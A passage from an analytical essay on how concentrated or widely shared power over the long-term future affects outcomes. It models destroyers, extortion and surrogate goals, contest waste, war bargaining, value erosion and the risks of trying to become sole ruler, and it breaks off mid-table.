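People could also agree on something worthless or harmful. For example, Forethought suggests they might leave large parts of space as nature reserves, which might have no value, or punish wrongdoers excessively, which would have negative value. If they had pursued private projects instead, the results might have been at least slightly good. Forethought doesn't expect these cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

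How reassuring this is depends on how bad the harmful cases could be. Suppose that private projects would give the future a score of 0.02, while a fully funded consensus good has an 80 percent chance of scoring 0.3, a 15 percent chance of scoring 0, and a 5 percent chance of scoring −1. Funding the consensus good then has an expected value of 0.19, far better than leaving people to their own projects. If the harmful outcome scored −5 instead, the expected value would fall to −0.01, and coordinating to fund the good would be worse than leaving people to their own projects.

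## Whether a share for everyone also empowers the worst values

Suppose one person in 1,000 would use whatever they control to create as much suffering as possible. If a randomly chosen person ruled everything, there would be a 0.1 percent chance that all resources were used this way. An equal split would make a smaller disaster certain, because these people would control 0.1 percent of everything, or about 20 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. If suffering is proportional to the resources used to create it, the expected amount is the same either way.

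An equal split ties with a single ruler only if the ruler is chosen at random and people do as they please with their own shares. If cruel people are 50 times as likely as others to win a struggle for power, the risk of a ruler who creates suffering rises to 4.8 percent, while an equal split still gives such people 0.1 percent of resources. People who share power can also forbid the worst uses of resources, which nobody can do to a sole ruler, or pay the owners of those 20 million galaxies to do something else. But if people are known to pay to prevent suffering, others have a reason to threaten harm that they never wanted to do. Such threats could make an equal split worse than a random ruler.

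### When one destroyer is enough

One person can cause harm far out of proportion to their share. To account for this, Forethought adds destroyers to its model of bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers. A destroyer might start a race for space that wastes most of the resources there, or trigger false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. In the model, the value of the future is still B / (B + R) unless there is at least one destroyer, in which case it is 0.

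The earlier formula needs one more term. Let d be the chance that a randomly chosen holder is a destroyer. A group of N holders contains no destroyer with probability (1 − d)^N, and contains no destroyer, bodhisattva or rival with probability (1 − d − p − q)^N. The difference between the two is the chance that the group has no destroyer but does have someone who wants the distant galaxies. Bodhisattvas on average make up p/(p + q) of those who want them, so

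expected value = p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N].

An extra holder helps while the group probably lacks a bodhisattva, and mostly adds risk once it probably has one. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and treating all three rates as small, gives

best N ≈ ln((d + p + q)/d) / (p + q).

If bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000 and destroyers are 1 in a million, the best N is about 26,500, with an expected value of 0.48. The table keeps bodhisattvas and rivals at 1 in 10,000 in every column except the last. The last column averages over Forethought's guesses, which range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million for destroyers, and uses equal rates for bodhisattvas and rivals.

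| Random power holders | Destroyers 1 in 10,000 | Destroyers 1 in a million | Destroyers 1 in 100 million | All rates unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | About 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forethought puts the best number of power holders at about 10,000. With all rates unknown, the formula peaks at around 17,000, but the curve is so flat near the peak that 10,000 or 30,000 would do almost as well. In the bottom row, eight billion people would include about 80 destroyers even at the lowest rate, so in the model, sharing power among all of humanity is no better than extinction.

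That conclusion depends entirely on whether one holder could destroy so much, which Forethought thinks rather unlikely. In the most plausible scenario, power holders spread out through space and a destroyer works in secret until the others can no longer stop him. But the others would probably foresee this, and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that technology ever gives a lone holder this ability, and that 1 person in a million is a destroyer. Sharing power among everyone then has an expected value of 0.45, compared with about 0.50 for a group of the best size and still 0.0001 for a random ruler. The danger from destroyers is a reason to control certain technologies, but a fairly weak reason to exclude people from power. Exclusion might not even work, since some of the eight billion people excluded might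 still get the same technology.

### How threats turn a small share into a large one

Most harmful people couldn't destroy the universe, but they could gain a great deal by threatening smaller harms. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

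The size of the concession depends on how bad the threatened act is. If Alice controls 1 percent of all resources and could use them for something Bob considers 50 times as bad as their best use is good, carrying out the threat would be as bad for him as losing half of all resources. He would therefore give up as much as half to prevent it, if he had that much and was sure she would otherwise carry out the threat.

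People who sincerely want to do harm can gain the same kind of leverage without bluffing. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) gives an example. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want, and would agree on, if they knew more and had thought further. In the version Cederborg examines, delegates for every person bargain as though a lottery would decide the final vote, much like the moral parliament described earlier. If a few fanatics believe that everyone else deserves eternal torture, their delegates will vote for it unless the others agree to a lesser punishment, and the others will accept almost anything to avoid even a small chance of eternal torture.

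Arbital's page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* includes a 2023 note in which Yudkowsky accepts the objection. In his example, 1 percent of people want to create a Hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. For the other 99 percent, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. Because this value is negative, they would let the 1 percent use every resource as they liked in exchange for not creating Hell.

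More generally, if fanatics make up a fraction t of the population and their Hell is H times as bad as Heaven is good, they can demand up to t × (1 + H) of all resources. If 1 in 1,000 people are fanatics and H is 100, they can demand up to about 10 percent of all resources, or about a hundred times their equal share.

A commenter on Cederborg's post replied that true fanatics are rare, so their votes would count for little. They also suggested that minds designed for happiness might be able to feel roughly as much happiness as suffering, unlike evolved animals, whose worst suffering may far exceed their greatest happiness. The second reply is better, because if 1 in 1,000 people are fanatics, they can demand only 0.2 percent when H is 1 but everything when H is 1,000.

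The bargaining rule that empowers fanatics gives weight to strong feelings, so it also protects people who strongly oppose cruelty. Arbital suggests that a small minority who care intensely about animals should be able to prevent harm to them, because hardly anyone else would gain much from that harm. The rule will help both groups unless it also restricts which feelings count. Cederborg proposes ignoring any preference about a person unless it reflects concern for her wellbeing or she would approve of counting it. Simply dropping the lottery would let a narrow majority do whatever it liked to everyone else.

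### What carried-out threats could cost

Nobody would need to carry out a threat if everyone knew who would give in. People carry out threats when they misjudge one another or have bound themselves in advance. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to prevent vast future suffering, describes the second danger in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. AI systems may be able to make commitments that others can trust, which would help them cooperate. But two systems could also commit to incompatible demands, and then neither could back down.

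Even a few carried-out threats could cancel the gains from moral trade. Suppose trade raises the value of the future from 0.01 to 0.30, and carried-out threats produce things 100 times as bad as the best things are good. The gain disappears if they use 0.29 percent of resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the future could end up worse than nothing if people can't prevent threats.

People with good values could lose heavily even if nobody carried out a threat. Forethought points out that they may be less willing to threaten others, so extortion would tend to move resources away from them. They might also be easier to extort, since they care about more beings that a threatener could harm.

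A sole ruler avoids these losses because nobody else has enough power to threaten him. However, once power is divided, adding more holders needn't make threats worse. If one person in 100 would use extortion, such people control about 1 percent of resources whether the group has a thousand members or a billion. It probably matters more whether any authority can stop them. A billion people under one government may be better protected than three superpowers with no authority above them.

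### Refusing, deflecting and softening threats

The simplest defence against threats is a policy of refusing them. Suppose a threatener would gain 9 units if the victim gave in, and lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat if the victim refused. The threatener can expect to gain only if the victim gives in more than 10 percent of the time, so a victim known to give in less often than that should receive no threats from anyone who calculates correctly.

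If the threatener miscalculates or doesn't believe the victim, the victim suffers all the harm. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, adds that threateners might punish people for adopting such a policy, to discourage others. He doesn't think this rules the policy out, but he would prefer people to have some protection first.

The protection he has in mind is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that gives threateners something harmless to attack. In his example, Alice fears death threats, so she changes her values to care even more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere unless she pays him. She may still lose her money, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, the only result is a harmless piece of metal. Surrogate goals limit the damage from carried-out threats but do not prevent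 extortion itself.

Few people could change their values this way, but developers might build such a goal into an AI agent. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat to spend the same money harming their user. They tested four methods on 101 scenarios. Training the model on examples worked much better than instructing it. So did a three-step procedure in which the model identifies the substitute threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. It also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour.

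These results suggest that developers can build the behaviour fairly precisely, at least when the agent's only options are to give in or refuse. They don't show that a threatener would trust the behaviour. The threatener has to believe that the agent really cares about the money being burned, and must find threatening to burn it about as attractive as the original threat. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* calls the second condition a major obstacle, because neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

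Surrogate goals are also harder to use when there are many power holders. If Alice's relatives want her to live too, and each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a death threat still puts pressure on the whole family, while the platinum sphere matters only to Alice. Bob may then go back to threatening her life. A consensus good would be an even more tempting target, because billions of people would care about it. To deflect threats against it, they would all have to adopt the same surrogate goal, but Baumann notes that some of them might do better by choosing a different one.

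Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, an agreement that leaves every party at least as well off as they would be without it, however they would otherwise have behaved. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a version of Chicken. Each player either dares or swerves. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1.

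The players could agree to settle the matter on paper. They would first commit to converting each result into real actions and payments, and then each would secretly write "dare" or "swerve". The commitments would turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
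| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The paper game has the same strategic structure as the original, so the players have no reason to behave differently in it. They can therefore both accept the agreement even if each expects the other to swerve. A simple promise to take turns daring would fail in that case, because each would think he was giving something up. In this example, the extra value comes from an option that gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never otherwise choose it, but the agreement uses it and the first player compensates him.

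The method requires binding commitments, ideally ones that others can check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that an observer can verify afterwards from the players' actions, using the example of two countries that both claim a sea passage opened by melting ice. But even under a perfect agreement of this kind, bullies keep their advantage, because whoever would have won by daring still wins. Two stubborn players also still do some damage.

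### A common floor of prohibitions

Laws could prevent more of the damage if they were enforceable everywhere. Forethought thinks it would be worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if this required considerable sacrifices, but doubts that all groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. Groups that expect to gain from extortion have a reason to refuse.

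A law against threats would also be difficult to apply. Baumann considers it quite hard to tell threats from trade. If the owner of a galaxy asks for payment in return for not creating miserable minds, he could be an extortionist, or he could sincerely want those minds for some purpose and be offering a fair trade. A law against creating miserable minds avoids this problem because it forbids the act whatever the owner's motive. It would restrain sincere sadists, and it would also make the threat empty if people expected the authorities to enforce it.

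Such a law could be part of a common floor, a short list of things nobody may do with their share. Many people would presumably support it, since few gain anything from torture. But a government strong enough to enforce the floor in every galaxy could also enforce other bans, including the kind described earlier, in which a majority outlaws the experiences a minority values most.

The balance depends on how bad the worst uses are. Suppose again that 0.1 percent of resources would go to creating suffering, and that the floor would prevent 99 percent of that suffering. The future would otherwise be worth 0.30, but there is some chance that the government will also ban the best uses and destroy 99 percent of that value.

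| How bad the worst uses are, relative to how good the best are | Value the floor saves | Highest acceptable chance of a ban on the best uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.0099 | 3% |
| 100 times | 0.099 | 33% |
| 1,000 times | 0.99 | Any |

The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about politics could still disagree about the floor. Someone who thinks suffering and happiness are roughly symmetrical should worry more about the bans. Someone who thinks the worst suffering is vastly worse than the best happiness is good should accept a large risk of bad laws to prevent it.

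The wording of the floor could reduce this conflict. A constitution might require near-unanimity to add a prohibition, or allow prohibitions only to protect the beings who would suffer. Cederborg's rule about preferences suggests a similar test. A majority's disgust at a strange but blissful mind would not justify a ban under this test, because the mind itself would presumably object. The test fails for minds designed to welcome mistreatment, so lawmakers would need to consider wellbeing as well as consent. Requiring near-unanimity could also let a small group that favours harsh punishment block a ban on it.

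### Views that put suffering first

Some moral views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. People who hold them worry especially about *s-risks*, which *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* describes as paths to vastly more suffering than Earth has contained so far. The essay argues that avoiding them is a reasonable aim on many other moral views too.

On the most extreme of these views, only suffering counts. The scale from extinction to the best feasible future then no longer works, because a future with no suffering is no better than an empty one. The bodhisattva model is no longer useful either, because it gives a score of about 0 to an easygoing ruler who leaves the distant galaxies empty, though on this view he has done almost nothing wrong. Someone who painlessly destroyed everything would be far less worrying than a sadist who controlled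 one galaxy.

The remaining comparison is between a small, certain harm and a total but unlikely one. The next table is based on the earlier example, in which one person in 1,000 would create suffering. Nothing else in the example causes suffering, except in cases where threats are carried out.

| Arrangement | Expected share of resources that creates suffering | Chance of suffering on a galactic scale |
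|---|---|---|
| Random ruler | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ruler from a struggle that favours cruel people 50-fold | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Equal split | 0.1% | Nearly 100% |
| Equal split, with carried-out threats using another 0.5% | 0.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Equal split, with a floor that prevents 99% of harm | 0.001% | Nearly 100% |

Someone who wants to minimise expected suffering should prefer the equal split with a floor. But 0.001 percent of resources is still 200,000 galaxies. Someone who thinks that any suffering on that scale is a moral disaster, and that more of it adds relatively little, would prefer a random ruler to every equal split in the table. They might even prefer the ruler who emerges from a struggle, which reverses the ranking on most other views. Only a nearly perfect floor would change this preference.

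Less extreme views can also rank the arrangements differently once threats are included. Forethought considers a case where carried-out threats use a small but meaningful share of future resources. A mostly great future then seems likely only if the value of the future has an upper limit, goods and bads count towards a single total, and bads don't weigh much more than goods. It seems unlikely if bads weigh much more or if goods and bads have separate limits, and in some cases the future would probably be worse than extinction. If people could prevent threats, the outlook would be much better on every view with an upper limit.

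A person whose first priority is preventing suffering still has a reason to want many power holders. If one person in 1,000 shared her priority, a random group of 10,000 power holders would include about ten who did, and they could pay those who are careless about suffering to avoid causing it. A single random ruler would almost certainly not share her priority, and she would have nothing to offer him. But these ten people would also be the easiest to extort, because they would give up the most to prevent a threatened harm. For them, the value of sharing power widely depends more on whether the worst acts are banned before bargaining starts than on how many people hold power.

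## Conflict and waste among many power holders

Even power holders who wish nobody harm can waste much of the future's value through conflict and competition with one another. They may use up resources competing for larger shares, fight wars that destroy what they are fighting over, or give up things they care about to keep pace with competitors. A single ruler with no rivals would avoid all of these losses, which is one of the best arguments for concentrating power.

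### How much rivals spend

Economists study rivalry using *contests*, games in which people spend resources to improve their chances of winning a prize. In the version that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, N contenders compete for a prize worth V. Each contender's chance of winning equals his share of total spending, and nobody gets his spending back. If one contender spends x and the others together spend Y, his expected gain is

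V × x / (x + Y) − x.

He will raise his spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to his expected winnings, which happens when

V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1.

If the contenders are identical, they all spend the same amount in equilibrium, so Y = (N − 1)x. Substituting this gives x = V(N − 1)/N² for each contender. Together they spend

total = V × (N − 1)/N.

Two contenders therefore waste half the prize, ten waste 90 percent, and a hundred waste 99 percent.

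Waste on this scale would wipe out the benefit of a larger group in the bodhisattva model. When bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000, going from one random power holder to 1,000 raises the expected value from 0.0001 to about 0.09. But if the 1,000 fought over all resources in this way, only a thousandth would be left, and the expected value would be about 0.00009. No group size N would do better than a single random power holder, because the chance of including someone who wants the distant galaxies grows at most in proportion to N, while the resources left over shrink in proportion to 1/N.

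### When rivals waste less

The formula assumes that every resource goes to whoever fights hardest for it. If laws or treaties reliably protected 99 percent of resources, even a million contenders would waste at most 1 percent, apart from the cost of the protection. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that even fairly secure property is expensive to enforce. They count lobbying and lawsuits as conflict, along with war, and conclude that conflict costs far more than the economic distortions usually blamed on taxes and trade barriers.

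Before anyone settles space, contenders also have at most one solar system's resources between them, so a struggle over 20 billion galaxies could use up only a tiny part of what is at stake. Waste could approach the formula's figures only if rivalry continued after settlement, for example if each owner had to devote most of a galaxy to defending it.

The amount of waste also depends on how decisive spending is. In the general model in Corchón's *The theory of contests*, each contender's chance of winning is proportional to his spending raised to a power ε. When ε is at most 1, total spending is ε times the amount in the basic formula, so ten contenders waste only 9 percent of the prize when ε is 0.1. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) notes that contenders waste the whole prize on average when ε is 2 or more. Spending would be highly decisive in a race where the first ship to arrive takes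 the whole galaxy.

Unequal contenders waste less than equal ones. In Corchón's model, ten equally strong contenders waste 90 percent. If eight of them instead need at least twice the resources for the same effect, those eight don't compete, and waste falls to 50 percent. If there are only two contenders and one needs ten times the resources for the same effect, they waste about 17 percent and the stronger one wins 91 percent of the time. So a world with one dominant power might waste less than a world of equals, though mostly because the weaker side has little chance of winning.

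Contenders also spend a smaller fraction of a large prize if each extra unit is worth less to them. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, show that this fraction falls towards zero as the prize grows. If ten contenders value their winnings at the square root of the amount, and each wins a million units, together they waste only 0.045 percent of the total prize. This may help explain why companies often spend little on lobbying compared with what they stand to gain, although people in laboratory contests, where prizes are small, tend to overspend. Easygoers would therefore have little reason to fight over distant galaxies, while people with linear values, including bodhisattvas and rivals, would have much more.

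Splitting a struggle into many battles doesn't much change how much contenders waste. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that contenders in such struggles always spend less than the whole prize on average, but the upper limit it derives approaches the whole prize as the minimum length of the struggle increases.

### Armed peace and trade

Rivals who never fight may still arm heavily, because weapons get them better terms in a settlement. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) model two equal sides that divide their resources between weapons and useful production, and can seize each other's output. When each side's chance of winning equals its share of the weapons, both spend half their resources on arming.

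Trade can be harmful when property is insecure. In another of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, two countries contest some land, divide it according to their military strength, and then use land and labour to produce goods. If the world price of land is above the domestic price, opening the land to world trade makes it more valuable, so both countries arm more. Suppose land and labour matter equally in production, each country has one unit of labour, and they contest one unit of land. If the world price of land is 50 percent above the domestic price, trade raises the share of labour that each country devotes to weapons from a third to a half, and leaves both about 8 percent worse off than without trade. At much higher prices, trade can become worthwhile again. Moral trade in galaxies could backfire in a similar way if people could seize the galaxies they wanted to sell.

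### Why bargaining fails

War destroys resources, so both sides should usually be able to find a deal they prefer to fighting. Suppose country A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war against country B, and war would destroy resources worth a tenth of the prize on each side. A expects to get 0.5 of the prize's value from fighting, and B expects 0.3. Both would be better off with any division that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree: they have private information, they can't make binding promises, or they can't divide the prize.

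A country may know more than its opponent about its own strength, and it has a reason to exaggerate. If A has a secret weapon that gives it a 90 percent chance of winning, it will reject the deals above, but B can't easily tell whether A is bluffing. AI might make private information either more or less of a problem. It could help by inspecting military sites and forecasting how a war would go. But some capabilities lose their value when revealed. For example, a country that proves it can break into its rival's computers also shows its rival what to repair. Rapid progress would also make old estimates of each side's strength unreliable.

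A bigger worry is that rivals may be unable to bind themselves to their promises. Suppose A has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 30 percent chance next year, and war again costs each side 0.1 of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.6 to A. Next year, B will concede at most 0.4, whatever it promises today, because it could get 0.6 by fighting. If nearly all of the prize comes next year or later, A does better to attack now. AI could shift power this much within months if one country's systems began to improve themselves first.

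An advantage to striking first creates the same problem. Suppose A's chance of winning is f if it attacks first and s if B does. A will attack unless a deal gives it at least f minus its own cost of war, and B will attack unless A accepts at most s plus B's cost. Peace is therefore possible only if

f − s ≤ the two sides' combined costs of war.

Suppose two sides must divide something they could fight over, and each has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 30% chance if it is attacked first. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the total value in a war, then under any division at least one side would expect to gain by attacking. If each would lose 25%, neither would expect to gain by attacking as long as both receive at least 45%. Very destructive weapons can therefore make peace easier, but not if a surprise attack can disarm the other side.

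Caring about the future can make war more likely. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that victory can improve a country's position for a long time, while a short-term settlement doesn't. A country that values the future enough may therefore choose war even when both sides know each other's strength perfectly. Lock-in is an extreme case, since the winner might keep the advantage forever.

The joint AI-controlled force mentioned earlier could make promises easier to enforce, but only if it was ready before the dangerous shift in power.

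Fearon found indivisible prizes the least convincing of his explanations for war, because countries can usually pay each other or link one issue to another. Space should reduce this problem further, since two powers can divide 20 billion galaxies quite finely, although they still can't share the position of sole world ruler.

Adding more armed powers creates many more opportunities for bargaining to fail. Two powers form one pair, ten form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a war that ended civilisation, the chance of avoiding all such wars would be 99.9 percent with two powers, about 96 percent with ten, and under 1 percent with a hundred. This calculation overstates the effect of adding powers, because most pairs have little to fight about, and an aggressor may face an alliance of everyone else. On a linear view, wars that civilisation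 recovers from matter much less, since a delay of a few decades would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by only a tiny fraction. Such wars could still do lasting damage by putting worse people in power.

### Competition that wears away values

People can also lose what they value without a war. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson (1998) studied which kinds of settlers would end up at the edge of an expanding civilisation. Settlers choose how long to stay at each stop, how many new ships to send and how fast to send them. Whatever the original civilisation wanted, the settlers at the frontier will be descendants of those whose choices got them there first. If speed gives settlers an advantage, they may burn resources that slower settlers could have used far better.

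Small differences in growth rate compound over generations. Suppose fast settlers start 2.1 new colonies per generation, while slower ones, who keep more resources for living well, start 2.0. If the two types are equal in number at first, the fast settlers will outnumber the slower ones by about 17,000 to one after 200 generations.

Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), worries that competition could also change minds. Digital people might hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised programs, until no conscious person remained. Or they might stay conscious but give up play, art and friendship, because these no longer helped anyone survive. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could reliably control this kind of evolution. Allan Dafoe calls the broader problem *value erosion* in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020). Whenever something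 people value makes them less competitive, competition pressures them to give it up, even if everyone would prefer to keep it.

One reply is that patient people can compete without changing their aims. Someone who cares about the distant future has as much reason to expand quickly as someone who values only expansion, and can put the resources to good use later. Carl Shulman made a similar argument in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. Settlers could send the fastest possible ships onward and still have most of a star's energy left for flourishing lives behind the frontier. In the example above, patient settlers would also found 2.1 colonies per generation, so they would keep up.

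This reply works well against the fear that selfish or empty values must win, especially if AI can preserve people's goals accurately over very long periods. It works less well if competing requires people to become the unconscious systems that Bostrom describes, or if the competition never ends and they never get to use what they have saved. Patience also doesn't prevent wasteful races, since two equally patient and kind groups could burn most of a galaxy's resources trying to reach the next galaxy first.

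An enforceable agreement could prevent both problems. Before leaving the solar system, settlers could divide up the galaxies and limit how much they burn on the way, so that arriving early would gain them nothing. Enforcing the agreement would be hard with ships millions of light years apart. The parties might have to build it into the AI systems on every ship before departure, and even one group that left without these systems could restart the race.

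### Wide access to AI that can design weapons

Seth Herd prefers a single ruler to wide access to powerful AI, partly because he expects wide access to be unstable. He worries about AI that obeys its owner, can make itself more capable and can invent new weapons, which he compares to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. He doesn't object to wide access to today's systems and thinks it might make the world safer.

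He supposes that many people own such systems. One of them could tell an AI to hide, build factories underground or in space, and keep improving itself until it could win. It might design viruses that target particular people, release tiny assassin drones, or trick governments into launching nuclear weapons. An attacker would need only one method that worked, so defenders would have to prepare for every kind of attack, including ones nobody had thought of. Since whoever attacked first would probably win, the most ruthless owner would have the advantage. The only way to stop this would be to watch every place where someone could build weapons or run AI, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent.

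The premise that attackers have the advantage is plausible for some weapons and doubtful for others. Some of Herd's critics accept it for engineered diseases but not in general. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and attacks on software. In both models, extra investment on both sides first helps attackers and later helps defenders. With software, defenders who search hard enough can find and repair nearly every flaw before attackers use it. But Herd's argument only requires attackers to have the advantage with one kind of weapon. If there were ten kinds and defenders had an independent 95 percent chance of being able to stop each, they would have only about a 60 percent chance of being able to stop them all.

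However, a weapon that can kill many people doesn't necessarily let its owner rule the survivors. Suppose a hidden group with 0.1 percent of the world's resources fights everyone else in a basic Tullock contest. It wins 0.1 percent of the time. If each unit of its effort counts for 100 times as much as a defender's, it still wins only about 9 percent of the time. Herd's case is stronger if such attempts are common, since the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds would then be more than 60 percent. Wide access to such weapons makes repeated attempts more likely.

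Critics also see a tension in the premise that the first attacker wins. If a first strike could secure the world, the first owner of such an AI could use it to stop anyone else from getting one, so access would never become wide. If it couldn't, a later attacker shouldn't expect to win easily either. Herd replies that a strike might be possible but so bloody and risky that decent owners would put it off until someone worse acted. This answer is reasonable but depends on how quickly the advantage passes from one owner to another. Early leaders may also be vulnerable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to sabotage any project that looks close to giving one country dominance.

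Another reply is that every owner would have superhuman AI advisers. If a war of all against all would obviously be a disaster, these advisers should warn their owners and suggest ways to cooperate. Good advice would prevent wars that start from mistakes, but it wouldn't restrain someone who was willing to risk disaster for a chance of ruling. An honest adviser might also confirm that waiting was dangerous.

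The weakest step in the argument is from surveillance to concentrated power. Herd himself suggests that several parties could run a monitoring system together, using encryption and AI systems whose workings anyone could check. These systems would report a hidden weapons factory without revealing anything else about people's lives. He doesn't know whether this is achievable, and a faulty version could be terrifying. Even if there had to be a single monitoring system, billions of people could have a say in how it was run.

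### Armed units and people with a say

Losses from rivalry and war grow with the number of groups that can fight independently, and depend much less on how many people have a say within each group. Corchón supports the second claim with a model of a contest between two groups, in which each group's members want the same outcome and contribute voluntarily. If each extra unit of effort is as burdensome to a member as the last, a group's total effort doesn't depend on its size, so two countries of a billion people each would waste no more than two countries of a million. If each extra unit is more burdensome than the last, a larger group makes more effort in total, though each member makes less.

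The last column of the table applies the basic Tullock formula and leaves out disputes within each armed unit.

| Arrangement | People with a say | Independent armed units | Contested resources spent on rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Ten rulers with separate armies | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| Two democracies | Billions | 2 | 50% |
| One world democracy | Billions | 1 | 0% |
| A weapon-designing AI for every person | Billions | Billions | Nearly 100% |

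The difference is just as large in the bodhisattva model. With both rates at 1 in 10,000, a random group of 10,000 power holders has an expected value of 0.43 if one authority protects their shares. If they belong to two armed blocs that contest everything but still allow trade between their members, the expected value is about 0.22. If each of the 10,000 has a separate army, it is about 0.00004.

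People who share one government still compete with each other through lobbying, lawsuits and elections. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming stable groups reduces conflict overall, even when members have to fight over how to divide their winnings. They also find that if managing disputes within a group uses any resources, putting everyone in a single group generally isn't most efficient. A world democracy would therefore still waste some resources, and the best number of separately armed groups could be more than one.

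Giving one person all the authority within a unit may not reduce this internal waste. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that law, checks and balances and other ways of distributing power help modern states restrain conflict. Older states that depended on an individual ruler found it harder to make lasting promises, including promises to leave people's property alone.

Herd also thinks a small cooperative group controlling one AI would keep most of the advantages of a single ruler, with less risk that an exceptionally bad person would be in charge. He thinks it would be much better still if the group took direction from the public. A critic argued that an AI able to weigh one person's competing wishes should also be able to weigh those of many people. Herd doubted this, because early systems may need precise instructions, such as an order to shut down for repairs, and humanity as a whole rarely wants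 anything so specific. An elected body could give those orders, though it might be slower than a single person in an emergency.

Value erosion also depends on how independent the units are, but companies and space colonies can put competitive pressure on one another without fighting. A common authority could limit this pressure while leaving billions of people free to use their own shares in different ways.

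### What it costs to become sole ruler

To become a sole ruler, a person must first defeat their rivals in a struggle over all resources, instead of only the small part that laws leave unprotected. Herd's optimistic estimates for one person's rule apply once that person has secure control, so they don't include the chance that the struggle ends in disaster.

Herd acknowledges this danger elsewhere. If AI develops fairly slowly, he expects the leader would have to stop other projects by hacking them and then watch for new ones. This could fail or escalate to nuclear war. Rivals who expected to lose everything would have a strong reason to attack while they still could, as A does in the example of shifting power. A quiet takeover of one government might avoid this at first, but the new ruler would still face every other armed state.

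Suppose that an attempt at sole rule has a 60 percent chance of success, a 30 percent chance of failing and leaving power shared, and a 10 percent chance of causing a war that ends civilisation. Shared power leads to a future worth 0.30 if it lasts, but has a 20 percent chance of ending in such a war anyway, so its expected value is 0.24. If R is the value of the future under the ruler, the attempt is worth

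0.6R + 0.3 × 0.24.

This is above 0.24 only if R is more than 0.28. In the earlier example, where 10 percent of people have the right values, a random ruler's expected value is only 0.10. Someone who fully accepted Herd's argument, however, might think shared power had an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. R would then need to be only 0.07, and the attempt would be worthwhile even with a random ruler. The case for seizing power therefore depends heavily on pessimism about every other way of preventing war.

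Winning control of one country doesn't end conflict either. Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe that traditional hierarchies tend to reduce conflict among their subjects, but their rulers then fight each other with organised armies. Even a ruler of the whole world would have to prevent a struggle over the succession, or arrange never to need a successor. Countries could avoid a war of conquest by agreeing to create a single authority, but they would have to disarm at a pace that never let any of them win by attacking first.

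## One nation, a coalition of democracies, or all of humanity

A single authority over the world's armed forces could answer to the citizens of one nation, to a group of democracies or to everyone on Earth. The models of rare values give almost no reason to prefer the largest group. In the bodhisattva model, the benefit of extra power holders levels off at around a million, and the United States has about 340 million people. Even Iceland, with about 400,000 people, would do nearly as well as all of humanity.

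The table applies the earlier formula, with bodhisattvas and rivals equally common, and treats each group as a random sample of humanity.

| Who decides | Number of people | Both rates 1 in 10,000 | Rates unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
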